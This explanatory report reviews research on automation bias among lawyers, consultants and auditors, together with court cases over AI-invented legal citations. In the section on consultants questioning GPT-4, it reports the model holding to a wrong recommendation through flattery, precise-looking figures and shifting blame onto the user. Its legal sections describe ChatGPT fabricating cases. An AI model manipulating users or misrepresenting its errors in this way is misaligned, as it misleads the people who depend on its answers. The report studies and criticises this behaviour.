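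The AI group's first memos were 50–70% better than the control group's, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. In the paper, the average student without AI was at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI at the 71st, according to a bar journal article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. In this closed exercise, AI did not hallucinate more than the humans did. That is encouraging for supervised use, but it does not show how many of Gemini's mistakes the students accepted or whether they all read the sources as instructed.

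The second task showed no sign of the harm the researchers had predicted. One group answered an average of 3.86 of the six questions correctly, and the other 3.88. In the third task, where nobody had AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote better memos than those who had not.

Schwarcz believes that AI helped students understand the sources and that this understanding carried over to the client's problem. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo, the AI group's advantage in the third task disappeared, as he would expect if the benefit came from understanding the rule better.

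A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the AI group had better notes, not a better understanding. Students had their first memo beside them during the third task, and the AI group's memos were much better. Adjusting for the quality of the notes would remove the group's advantage under this explanation too. In the second task, when students had no notes, the groups scored almost the same. That task's six questions may be too few to detect a modest difference in understanding, but Schwarcz's explanation would be more convincing if the AI group had done better on them.

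The distinction matters because Schwarcz hopes that AI will also make junior lawyers better in oral argument and in meetings with clients and partners. An associate who has a good memo but doesn't understand the rule may have to look up the answer to a judge's unexpected question. On either explanation, the predicted immediate harm did not occur. Schwarcz stresses that the trial cannot show what years of such use would do to a lawyer's skills.

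A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that the trial's 75-minute limit was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. As a result, he said, the trial compared AI-assisted reading with rushed human reading. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, with fewer than 5,000 words, and that the researchers had tested the limit beforehand. He also noted that the control group used 69.46 minutes on average, which he thought showed that they had enough time.

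The average is weaker evidence than he suggests. If people used nearly 70 of 75 minutes on average, some probably finished with time to spare and others ran out. The AI group took about 61 minutes, so AI may have helped partly by giving students more time to think. But lawyers also work to deadlines, and that extra time would be useful to them. The objection mainly limits what the trial can show about an associate with a whole day to write the same memo.

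Another reader distinguished applying a known framework to new facts from working out which framework a messy situation needs. The trial tested students only on the first. Schwarcz also concedes that the tasks were artificial, since a partner rarely supplies the sources or tells an associate how to use AI. He thinks splitting the work into small steps may be one reason AI helped.

### Strong drafts that got worse

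In the last task, Gemini seemed to help the weaker students, but many of the best memos got worse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the lowest scorers gained nearly two points, while the highest-scoring memos lost as many as eight. The researchers had expected Gemini to improve everyone's memo.

Schwarcz's speculative explanation is that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to Gemini. He has noticed in his own writing that AI can change wording in ways that blur the meaning, and that a writer may miss this because he already knows what he meant. For example, a student might write that a court would "probably" enforce a restriction if the buyer knew about it, and an AI revision might say that courts enforce restrictions on informed buyers. The revision is shorter and smoother, but it removes the doubt, and a citation check would not catch the change.

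If Schwarcz is right, these students gave up sound answers of their own for the machine's, which is close to Goddard and colleagues' strict form of automation bias. The students with strong memos had already shown they could do the analysis, so ignorance of the law does not easily explain why they accepted the changes. The result also suggests that a lawyer can over-rely on a tool even when she asks it only to polish her prose.

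The trial can't confirm this, because everyone used AI for the revision. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the researchers compared students who had AI from the outset with students who had it only "as a final editor", not with students who never had it. This does not affect the results of the first three tasks, which the control group did without AI. But in the revision, fatigue rather than AI may have led students to make good memos worse in 20 minutes.

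Chance may also explain some of the pattern. Marks depend partly on luck, such as a generous grader or a fact the student happened to notice. The memos with the highest first marks were more likely to have benefited from luck, so their marks would tend to fall the second time even if the revision had no effect, and the lowest marks would tend to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline was due to luck and tiredness. To measure deference directly, the researchers would also need a record of each change Gemini proposed, whether it improved the memo and whether the student accepted it.

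Schwarcz suspects that the decline comes from something particular to revising finished work in a hurry, and he advises lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time. He doubts that the tool was simply too weak to help good students. He and his colleagues had found that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, but in the later trial Vincent and o1-preview helped the strong students too. Shaw and Nave's experiment partly supports his suspicion about hurry, because a timer made people less able to correct a wrong chatbot answer, though no more likely to follow one.

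### How often the research tools were wrong

How many errors reach a client depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the lawyer fails to notice. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and Dahl (2024) measured how often the tool is wrong, in a preregistered test of three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, but each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 on its own.

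Magesh and colleagues used "hallucination" more broadly than its usual sense of invented cases. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review for law librarians and lawyers, notes that such errors include real cases that a tool describes wrongly or cites where they do not apply. A lawyer who only checked that each case existed would miss these errors.

The figures describe products that were on sale by May 2024. The language models available to such products have improved a great deal since, so the figures are now useful mainly as a warning about vendors' promises. They also don't measure how much bad advice clients received, since nobody reviewed the answers. If lawyers had accepted 30% of the wrong answers, about 5% to 10% of all answers would have been wrong and uncorrected. If they had accepted 80%, the range would have been about 14% to 26%.

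A more recent paper, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), from Sunrise University in India, tested three general chatbots, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity, on 60 Indian contract law cases. All three showed a marked pattern of errors made with high confidence. The cases concentrated on one statute and a change in when courts will order a party to perform a contract, so the results do not give a general error rate for legal research.

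The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never found one. The researchers think students start checking after a bad experience. The reverse is equally possible, because students who never check citations are unlikely to discover fabricated ones. Either way, students who have never found a fabricated citation may have received some without knowing it.

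### Practising lawyers and judges

There is less evidence on practising lawyers. Nielsen and colleagues describe a field study by Chien and Kim (2024) in which 202 legal professionals judged that access to a language model, with training, had made them more productive. In another study, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the tool shaded the words that had influenced a summary, they took 83 seconds per complaint instead of 148 and said they trusted the summaries more. Because the employees could hand in only acceptable work, the researchers could not tell whether the faster checking was as accurate.

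*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant built for debt-collection cases. A court enters a default judgment for the side that sued when the other side never responds, so a reviewer may be the only person to notice that the claim is defective. The assistant linked its output to passages in the documents, and the researchers report significant gains in both speed and accuracy, which they think may be a first for a legal task. Accuracy on a defined review is a better guide to reliability than a general quality score, but average accuracy can rise even if the tool led some reviewers into errors they would have avoided without it.

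Judges have used simpler tools for much longer. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, and the judge may follow the score or ignore it. Nielsen and colleagues review mixed results. In a 30-month experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, preliminary findings suggested that a score had little effect on judges' decisions. But in Travis County, Texas, fewer defendants stayed in jail before trial after the county introduced scores.

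Judges in Virginia used scores selectively. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison, but the incarceration rate did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac (2021) found that judges departed from the scores towards leniency for young defendants and towards severity for black defendants. This looks more like under-reliance than automation bias, but the studies cannot establish under-reliance in the strict sense, because a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, and if she keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. Still, the racial pattern is a reason not to assume that a human who overrules a machine makes the decision fairer.

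### Planting errors in a memo

To measure over-reliance among practising lawyers, researchers would have to give them AI output that contains known errors. A realistic memo would be mostly right, but it might misdescribe a real case, leave out a controlling decision and cite an invented case. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, but these would be the easiest errors to detect, because a lawyer or a citation-checking program could look them up. Researchers would need to report each kind of error separately, since a lawyer who catches every invented case may still miss every omission.

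For each claim in the memo, researchers would record whether the lawyer accepted, corrected or deleted it, whether she opened the source, and how sure she was. Some lawyers should receive a memo with no errors, because otherwise someone who distrusts everything would look like an ideal reviewer.

Another group should research the question without AI, to show how many lawyers would have made the same mistakes on their own. A third group should receive the flawed memo with a junior colleague's name on it. If they missed just as many errors, the problem would be how lawyers review other people's work rather than a tendency to defer to AI in particular. Researchers could also ask half of the lawyers to write down their own view before reading the memo, and give some of them a subject outside their field.

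Such an experiment would need many lawyers. Suppose each memo contains one hidden error and 30 of 100 lawyers miss it. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 39%. If noting a view first reduced the rate from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 lawyers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three hours each and an assumed $300 an hour, the lawyers' time alone would cost more than $500,000. Putting several errors in each memo would reduce the number of lawyers needed, but lawyers who found two or three would probably start to read more carefully than they do at work.

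## What do experiments with consultants and auditors show?

Some experiments with consultants and auditors are closer than the legal trials to a test that plants an error in a memo. The researchers knew the right answer or had hidden a problem in the materials, so they could count how many professionals missed it. The largest experiment took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

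In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 BCG consultants tasks modelled on their normal work. The consultants were early in their careers, and their results could affect their bonuses. Each first did a similar task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on writing effective prompts.

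About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, from the first concept to the press release. Those who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 subtasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and earned marks at least 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise the chief executive of a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the numbers meant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted the case from one of BCG's job interviews and tested it beforehand to find a version that consultants could solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the data.

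| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand, while almost two-thirds chose the right one. If the 244 were otherwise like the group without AI, about 38 would have chosen the wrong brand without the tool, so access to it produced a net increase of about 47 wrong answers.

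Training seems to have made consultants do worse on the brand case. Those with training earned slightly higher marks on the shoe task than those who had GPT-4 alone, but on the brand case they did worst of all and spent the least time. The gap of about ten points between the two GPT-4 groups on that case is only suggestive, because it falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One possible explanation is that learning to get more out of a tool also encourages people to use it more, whether or not it suits the task.

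Graders who did not know which brand was right scored each recommendation for coherence, based on how clear and persuasive it was. Consultants with GPT-4 who chose the wrong brand scored roughly 7 out of 10, while consultants without AI who chose the right brand averaged 6. A partner who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. She might have caught the mistake by reading the interviews herself, but she would then have been repeating much of the work she had delegated.

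### What a 2023 model can still show

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A current model might well identify what the interviews implied and choose the right brand. The 60% and 70.6% figures therefore don't measure how often consultants go wrong with today's tools. Even in 2023, they didn't measure how often consultants went wrong with AI, because the researchers chose a case that was likely to mislead. The experiment used only one such case, so it also can't show how many of a consultant's ordinary tasks would have the same effect.

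The more durable finding is that people may not be able to tell from a task whether AI will do it well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. Consultants had no sign from the brand case that GPT-4 would fail at it. The researchers expect the frontier to move with each new model, so consultants who have learned where one model fails may have to learn this again for the next.

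It is harder to say where current models still fail. In *Management consulting is not a thin wrapper on intelligence*, an essay based on research from summer 2026, Moshtagi and Kapoor write that AI has improved dramatically at analysis, but that judgement, which includes interpreting evidence and deciding what questions to ask, has proved harder to train. The brand case required consultants to see that the interviews changed the meaning of the spreadsheet, which is closer to this kind of judgement than to analysis, but a current model would not necessarily fail at it.

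A later experiment with BCG staff suggests that using a tool does not by itself teach people its limits. Wiles, Krayer, Abbadi and colleagues gave 573 consultants who were not data scientists problems in programming, statistics and prediction. Some used GPT-4 and the others used search engines and technical forums. According to a Japanese news report on Head Topics, the researchers set problems that GPT-4 could not solve without human direction, yet the consultants who used it did better on all three kinds. But afterwards they were more likely than the others to expect GPT-4 to solve problems that it could not.

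The results of the two experiments are consistent if the effect of a flawed tool depends on what the person could do without it. Most consultants could solve the brand case alone, so a misleading answer could make their work much worse. They knew much less about data science, so even a tool that needed direction gave them a starting point.

### When consultants questioned the answer

Some consultants did question GPT-4's advice on the brand case. Several of the same researchers studied the consultants' chat logs in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo and colleagues. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article by Walsh from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, describes how GPT-4's replies changed as consultants kept asking.

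After a first challenge, GPT-4 produced more statistics in support of its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, the replies contained apologies, praise and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Continued questioning brought a wider mixture of arguments. Randazzo and colleagues sorted these tactics under the three headings of Aristotle's rhetoric:

- **Credibility.** GPT-4's replies apologised for errors but described them as minor, displayed calculations, or shifted responsibility to the user. One told a consultant that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
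- **Logic.** The replies added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis in ways that supported the first conclusion.
- **Emotion.** They echoed the consultant's wording, agreed with her assessment and used "we", as if the two were partners.

This differs from simple sycophancy because the tone was agreeable but the conclusion did not change. Suppose the tax adviser asks her tool whether it is sure about a filing date. If it thanks her for being careful, explains the calculation and repeats the date, the reply may feel like a second check, though she has consulted no new source.

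Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that GPT-4's design favours "adoption and stickiness". The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, but not why. Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, offers the simpler explanation that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. Many consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestion, which invites a one-sided argument.

Downes also doubts that the case has a correct answer, but 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose the brand that the researchers counted as right, which is good evidence that it does. His stronger objection is that the study used a 2023 model. Newer models may change their answers more readily when challenged, or produce better arguments for them.

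Accounts of the study differ on the number of consultants. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. The two numbers probably describe different groups. The 244 matches the total who had GPT-4 in the brand case (119 without training and 125 with it), and Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate its answers.

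The number of prompts fits this explanation. If 72 people had written all 4,339, each would have written about 60, or roughly one every 30 seconds in a task that took consultants with GPT-4 about half an hour. If 244 people wrote them, the average is about 18 each. If the explanation is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, although they may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet without saying so.

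The design cannot show that the tactics made consultants accept the wrong brand. GPT-4 produced the tactics in response to what each consultant wrote, so those who asked the most questions met the most persuasion, and they may also have been more sceptical or more confused than the rest. The random assignment in the main experiment shows that access to GPT-4 led to more wrong answers, but it can't separate consultants who were persuaded by the replies from those who simply accepted the first answer.

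To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give some consultants a version of the tool that answered challenges neutrally and compare the final recommendations. Steven Randazzo told Walsh that the user is persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of data and analysis "could overwhelm" users. The logs do support the narrower conclusion that asking GPT-4 to defend its answer was a poor test of whether the answer was right.

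### Graphs that somebody else built

Auditors often use tests they did not design. An auditor may inherit the graphs and calculations a predecessor used to look for suspicious figures, and some firms now have a central team build them.

Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, tested whether this matters. Their participants were 173 experienced senior-level auditors in the Netherlands, from the four largest firms and some medium-sized ones. The auditors used five graphs to judge whether the sales of one division of a fictitious client were plausible. Four graphs were consistent with the reported growth in sales. The fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and the size of the premises. A business that sells more every year while it loses staff and floor space may be inventing some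 of its sales.

One group helped develop the graphs before seeing them. A second group learned that a colleague had built them, and a third also received a memo explaining how. All three groups then saw the same graphs and supporting data.

AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of auditors who had helped to build the graphs said the account needed more work. The share was only 26% among those who inherited the graphs without a memo, and 34% among those who inherited them with one.

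The memo closed less than a third of the 28-point gap between building and inheriting, and about two-thirds of the auditors who received it still did not ask for more work. Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, calls the result with the memo "substantially better" in a release from his university, NC State (2025). The draft describes five conditions, including one without graphs and a variant of the memo condition, so each group may have had only about 35 people. The 28-point gap is large enough to take seriously with groups that small, but the eight-point improvement from the memo is much less certain.

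The researchers attribute this result to psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Someone who has put time into a test may feel responsible for what it finds. The abstract of the published version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026), reports that a statistical analysis supports this explanation. But the researchers randomly assigned only the work, so the result could have another cause. Auditors who choose data and check its reliability also have to think about what the data is for. An auditor who has just considered why headcount belongs in a test of sales may notice a fall in headcount because she understands the test better, whether or not she feels the test is hers.

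Every auditor who saw the graphs saw the warning sign, so the experiment can't show whether the builders were more discerning or just more inclined to ask for extra work. A version with five consistent graphs would help to answer this, because only a merely suspicious auditor would still ask for extra work.

In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that when analytic tools raised more false alarms, auditors applied less professional scepticism to the warning signs the tools identified. An auditor who has followed up nine harmless warnings has some reason to expect the tenth to be harmless too, so a central team that sets its tests to flag everything may teach auditors to ignore the flags.

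### A tool with a good reputation

Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, a review of research on data analytics tools in auditing, lists social context as one of five sources of difficulty. An auditor's social context includes her supervisor's preferences, and Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment on how those preferences interact with her opinion of her software.

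The 84 auditors in the experiment assessed goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. If the business later loses enough value, the buyer must write the goodwill down. Management had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the analysis that implied the valuation was too high.

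The researchers told some auditors that the partner in charge thought previous audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. Auditors gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner when they believed both that the partner wanted less scepticism and that the tool was unusually good. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference.

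The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature spreads to unrelated ones. They also think auditors with a sophisticated tool expect the partner to judge them more favourably for reaching the conclusion the client prefers. On the second explanation, the auditor can justify that conclusion to herself, and later to the partner, by saying that a sophisticated tool found no problem.

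The experiment combined two descriptions of the partner with two of the tool, making four groups of about 21 people. One of the researchers recruited the auditors through personal contacts. The small groups and the recruitment method mean the result needs repeating. It still shows how a tool might weaken an audit even if its output is perfect, because something the auditors had heard about the tool changed their judgement.

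### Rejecting a correct warning

Experienced auditors can also give too little weight to AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which auditors assessed a discount rate, the rate accountants use to convert future income into a present value. A business that will earn £10 million a year indefinitely is worth £100 million at a rate of 10% (10/0.10) but £125 million at 8% (10/0.08), so management can make an asset look more valuable by choosing a low rate.

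In the experiments, management proposed an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist advised the auditors that it was aggressive. All the auditors received the same advice, but some learned that the specialist had relied heavily on AI, while others learned that the specialist had relied on it less.

Before they saw the case, the auditors ranked their professional skills and wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills. Most ranked analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and information technology near the bottom. Those who wrote about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist was less competent. As a result, they were more willing to accept management's rate. This effect disappeared among those who wrote about their strongest skills.

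Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors who seem to distrust algorithms may be protecting their self-image. An auditor who built her career on knowing the accounting rules may be uncomfortable hearing that her firm now values skills she lacks, and dismissing the specialist's advice protects her sense of her own expertise. The writing exercise is an artificial way to provoke this feeling, but a senior auditor could get much the same message from a firm-wide email about digital skills.

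The aversion to AI-supported advice appeared after a prompt that drew attention to auditors' weaknesses, so the findings don't show that experienced auditors generally reject such advice. In the second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave the specialist's AI-supported advice more weight than a neutral group did. This was an improvement because the specialist was right. But the specialist was always right, so the experiments can't show whether confident auditors judge such advice better or simply follow it more, even when it is wrong.

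### How one profession makes both mistakes

Auditors in these experiments trusted tools too much in one case and too little in another. These errors seem less contradictory when compared with the figure that management wanted the auditor to accept.

| Experiment | The problem | When auditors were less sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Sales grew while staff and premises shrank | A colleague had built the graphs |
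| The goodwill experiment in Accounting Today | Management's valuation contained errors | The partner wanted less scepticism and the tool seemed sophisticated |
| Peecher and colleagues | Management's discount rate was aggressive | The specialist relied heavily on AI and the auditors had written about their weakest skills |

In each experiment, the less sceptical auditors moved towards management's figure. The same auditor could trust an impressive tool whose results are reassuring and dismiss an AI-supported specialist whose findings are unfavourable, because both decisions save work and avoid an argument with the client. A general trust or distrust of AI would not explain this combination.

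The pattern results partly from how the experiments were designed. The researchers wanted to study scepticism, so they gave auditors figures that deserved it and treated accepting those figures as the mistake. An auditor who wastes a week testing sound accounts because of a faulty alert has also over-relied on a tool, but these experiments could not detect that mistake.

The reasons for under-reliance also differ, and so would the remedies. An auditor who ignores a warning because most earlier ones were false needs a more accurate tool. One who ignores it because the graph belonged to her predecessor needs a better handover, and more accuracy might not help her much. One who ignores it because AI makes her feel obsolete may need reassurance about her skills. If the firm and the partner who signs the audit report see only the unexplored warning in the file, they cannot tell which of these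 happened.

### Who answered first, and who built the tool

In most of these experiments, professionals could get an answer from another source before working out their own. Consultants with GPT-4 could ask it to pick a brand before they opened the interview notes. The auditors in the goodwill and discount-rate experiments started from management's figure, as auditors usually do.

None of the researchers tested whether forming a view first would have helped. The BCG consultants began with a task of their own, but it concerned the company's sales channels, not its brands. Li and colleagues' auditors had to estimate the division's sales before comparing their estimate with the recorded figure, but every group with graphs saw them before making the estimate, including the auditors who had helped to build the graphs. The idea that an early view protects people fits these results and those of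 the doctors and the chatbot users, but it remains a conjecture in every case.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on building a tool versus inheriting one, because they assigned participants to one or the other at random. Their graphs involved no AI, but almost every professional who uses a language model has inherited it, usually with less explanation than the auditors got in their memo. An auditor can help choose the data for a set of graphs, but a consultant has no comparable role in training GPT-4.

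A firm can choose the kind of explanation that comes with the tool. Auditors who received the memo describing how a colleague had made the graphs followed up the warning somewhat more often. BCG trained some consultants to get better results from GPT-4, and they chose the wrong brand somewhat more often. Both differences are uncertain and the tasks had little in common, but a firm that offers only lessons in prompting should not assume that it has made its staff more careful.

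## What do the known failures in practice show?

In ordinary work, unlike in these experiments, an error becomes known only if somebody finds it. The best-documented errors are in court filings, because opponents and judges can look up every case a lawyer cites, and judges publish their decisions.

### A signature on a colleague's work

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and Mata's lawyers responded by citing cases that did not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the first well-known decision of its kind, the judge, Castel (2023), explained how this happened.

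Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, wrote the answer. He had always practised in New York's state courts, and the argument depended on federal bankruptcy law, which he did not know. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, Schwartz's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which invented several cases. At some point he searched for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he stood by it anyway. He told the judge he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up."

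Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers then wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it. When Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, Schwartz assembled excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated, and LoDuca signed again. In the invented *Varghese* opinion, a claim about one man's death turns into another man's complaint that an airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done after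 receiving Avianca's brief.

The two men made different mistakes. Schwartz showed almost textbook automation bias, since he gave the contrary evidence of the failed search less weight than the tool's output. He then went back to the same tool for the text of the cases, much as some of the BCG consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its answer. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, not on ChatGPT, and would probably have signed a filing that cited invented cases wherever they came from.

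### Three rounds of AI review

When Steven Feldman filed a brief in June 2025, he could hardly say, as Schwartz could in 2023, that he did not know a chatbot might invent cases. Two toy businesses had sued his client, Affable Avenue, over a trademark. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, and he attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The lawyer for another defendant noticed the errors within two days and sent him a list. Feldman asked that lawyer to check the corrected draft.

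In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla recorded Feldman's sworn account of how he researched and checked his brief. He had given up an expensive research subscription, so he looked for cases through Google. He ran some of his arguments through the research tool vLex, then put the brief through the citation checker Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he did not have time to go.

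Feldman suspected that the automated reviews had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him. She found that AI had invented the cases and that he had not verified them. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because lawyers must read the cases they cite.

If Feldman did run the three reviews, they did very little. If each had independently caught half of the fake cases, one in eight would have survived all three. The 14 that remained would then imply 112 fakes at the start, but the brief cited only 60 cases. The reviews must each have caught far fewer than half, missed the same fakes, or added some of their own. Feldman had told the other defendant's lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations", so he knew that at least some of them did not do the check he needed. Software that looks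 up each citation in a complete database can easily find an invented case. Feldman's case is a stronger argument against running checks without knowing what they test than against automated checking itself.

When Failla ordered him to explain himself, his response included a quotation that he attributed to *Mata* but that came from a law firm's article about the case. A few weeks later, with a hearing on his conduct approaching, he filed a third document, which cited another nonexistent case in place of a real one he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. By then another lawyer and the judge had warned him, so the third filing looks more like a refusal to do the work than misplaced trust in a machine.

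In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue because of its lawyer's conduct, before any court had decided whether the claims against the company were true. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him.

### A written policy

After *Mata*, many people first thought that firms should write rules. A June 2026 order from the Northern District of Mississippi, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, describes a firm that had done so. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city over unpaid legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer who sponsored her in the Mississippi court, and both sides cited cases that did not exist.

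| Lawyer | Role | What the lawyer did | Did the firm have an AI policy? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson | Lead, for Withers | Drafted a brief with an AI program and did not check the cases | No | $2,500 |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local, for Withers | Discussed the substance of drafts but did not check the citations | Yes | $1,000 |
| Kathryn Williams | Lead, for the city | Researched with her firm's AI tool and did not check the cases | Yes, and it required checking | $3,500 |
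| Mark McClinton | Local, for the city | Let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read | No | $1,000 |

Williams was a partner in her firm, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 covered AI. She first told the judge that the tool was built for the places where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, but then said that it did cover the region. The judge found that she knew of the gap and used the tool anyway. Neither the policy nor the training made anyone open the cases. Nothing in her account suggests that the firm required a second person to confirm that someone had opened them.

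Ridgeway and McClinton did not use AI themselves and did not know that their co-counsel had. Like LoDuca, they relied on another lawyer rather than on an AI tool. Lawyers who avoid AI can therefore still sign filings that contain AI-generated fabrications.

Wilson apologised at a hearing in January 2026. In March she again failed to check the tool's output, and filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes.

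Johnson v. Dunn, an earlier Alabama case, involved a much larger firm, Butler Snow. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* reports that the firm had required written approval and independent verification for generative AI since June 2023. One of its partners used ChatGPT to find citations and did not verify them. The firm then hired outside lawyers to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 of its other filings, and they found no other fake citations.

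When a policy makes lawyers check their citations, the invented ones never reach a judge, so court decisions don't record the policy's success. The failures at these two firms therefore don't show that policies are useless. The Butler Snow review is valuable because it is one of the few systematic checks of filings that nobody had complained about. It suggests that the partner's lapse was unusual within the firm, though many of the 2,400 citations may have come from ordinary research rather than AI.

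### Fake cases that opponents also missed

In *Withers*, neither side noticed the other's fabrications. Three documents contained six in total, and all four lawyers first learned of them when the judge wrote to them. American courts depend on each side to check the other's claims, so the lawyers' failure to notice is more worrying than the fines.

The applicant's brief in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration waiver appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, also contained two nonexistent cases and a false quotation. The applicant's lawyer was a former chief federal immigration judge, according to *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that she denied using AI and later wrote to the court that she had copied the passage from another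 brief, which nobody could locate. The judges admonished her but took no further action. They also said that the government lawyers' failure to catch the errors gave them pause, "albeit to a lesser degree" (quoted in EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, 2026).

The invented cases in *Dec* supported the standard of review, the rule for how closely an appeal court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on that rule. A lawyer with limited hours looks up the cases that hurt her client and has little reason to open one that supports a point she accepts. The ABA Journal quotes another court that told lawyers to do at least a basic check of the other side's citations, because judges "should not be left as the last line of defense".

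The court found the lawyer's denial plausible. If the denial was true, the second office had copied an invented case from another brief without using any AI tool. Software could have created the case years earlier, and each lawyer who copied it would have made it look more familiar.

The best-known English case, *Ayinde*, has a similar uncertainty. Lawyers for a man challenging a decision of the London Borough of Haringey cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025) writes in *The insider* that there was "no accepted explanation" of where they came from, though people pointed to AI. Mosby notes in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that the barrister could not explain them to the court's satisfaction. The barrister was working with solicitors at Haringey Law Centre, so both she and the solicitors could have looked the cases up before the court saw them.

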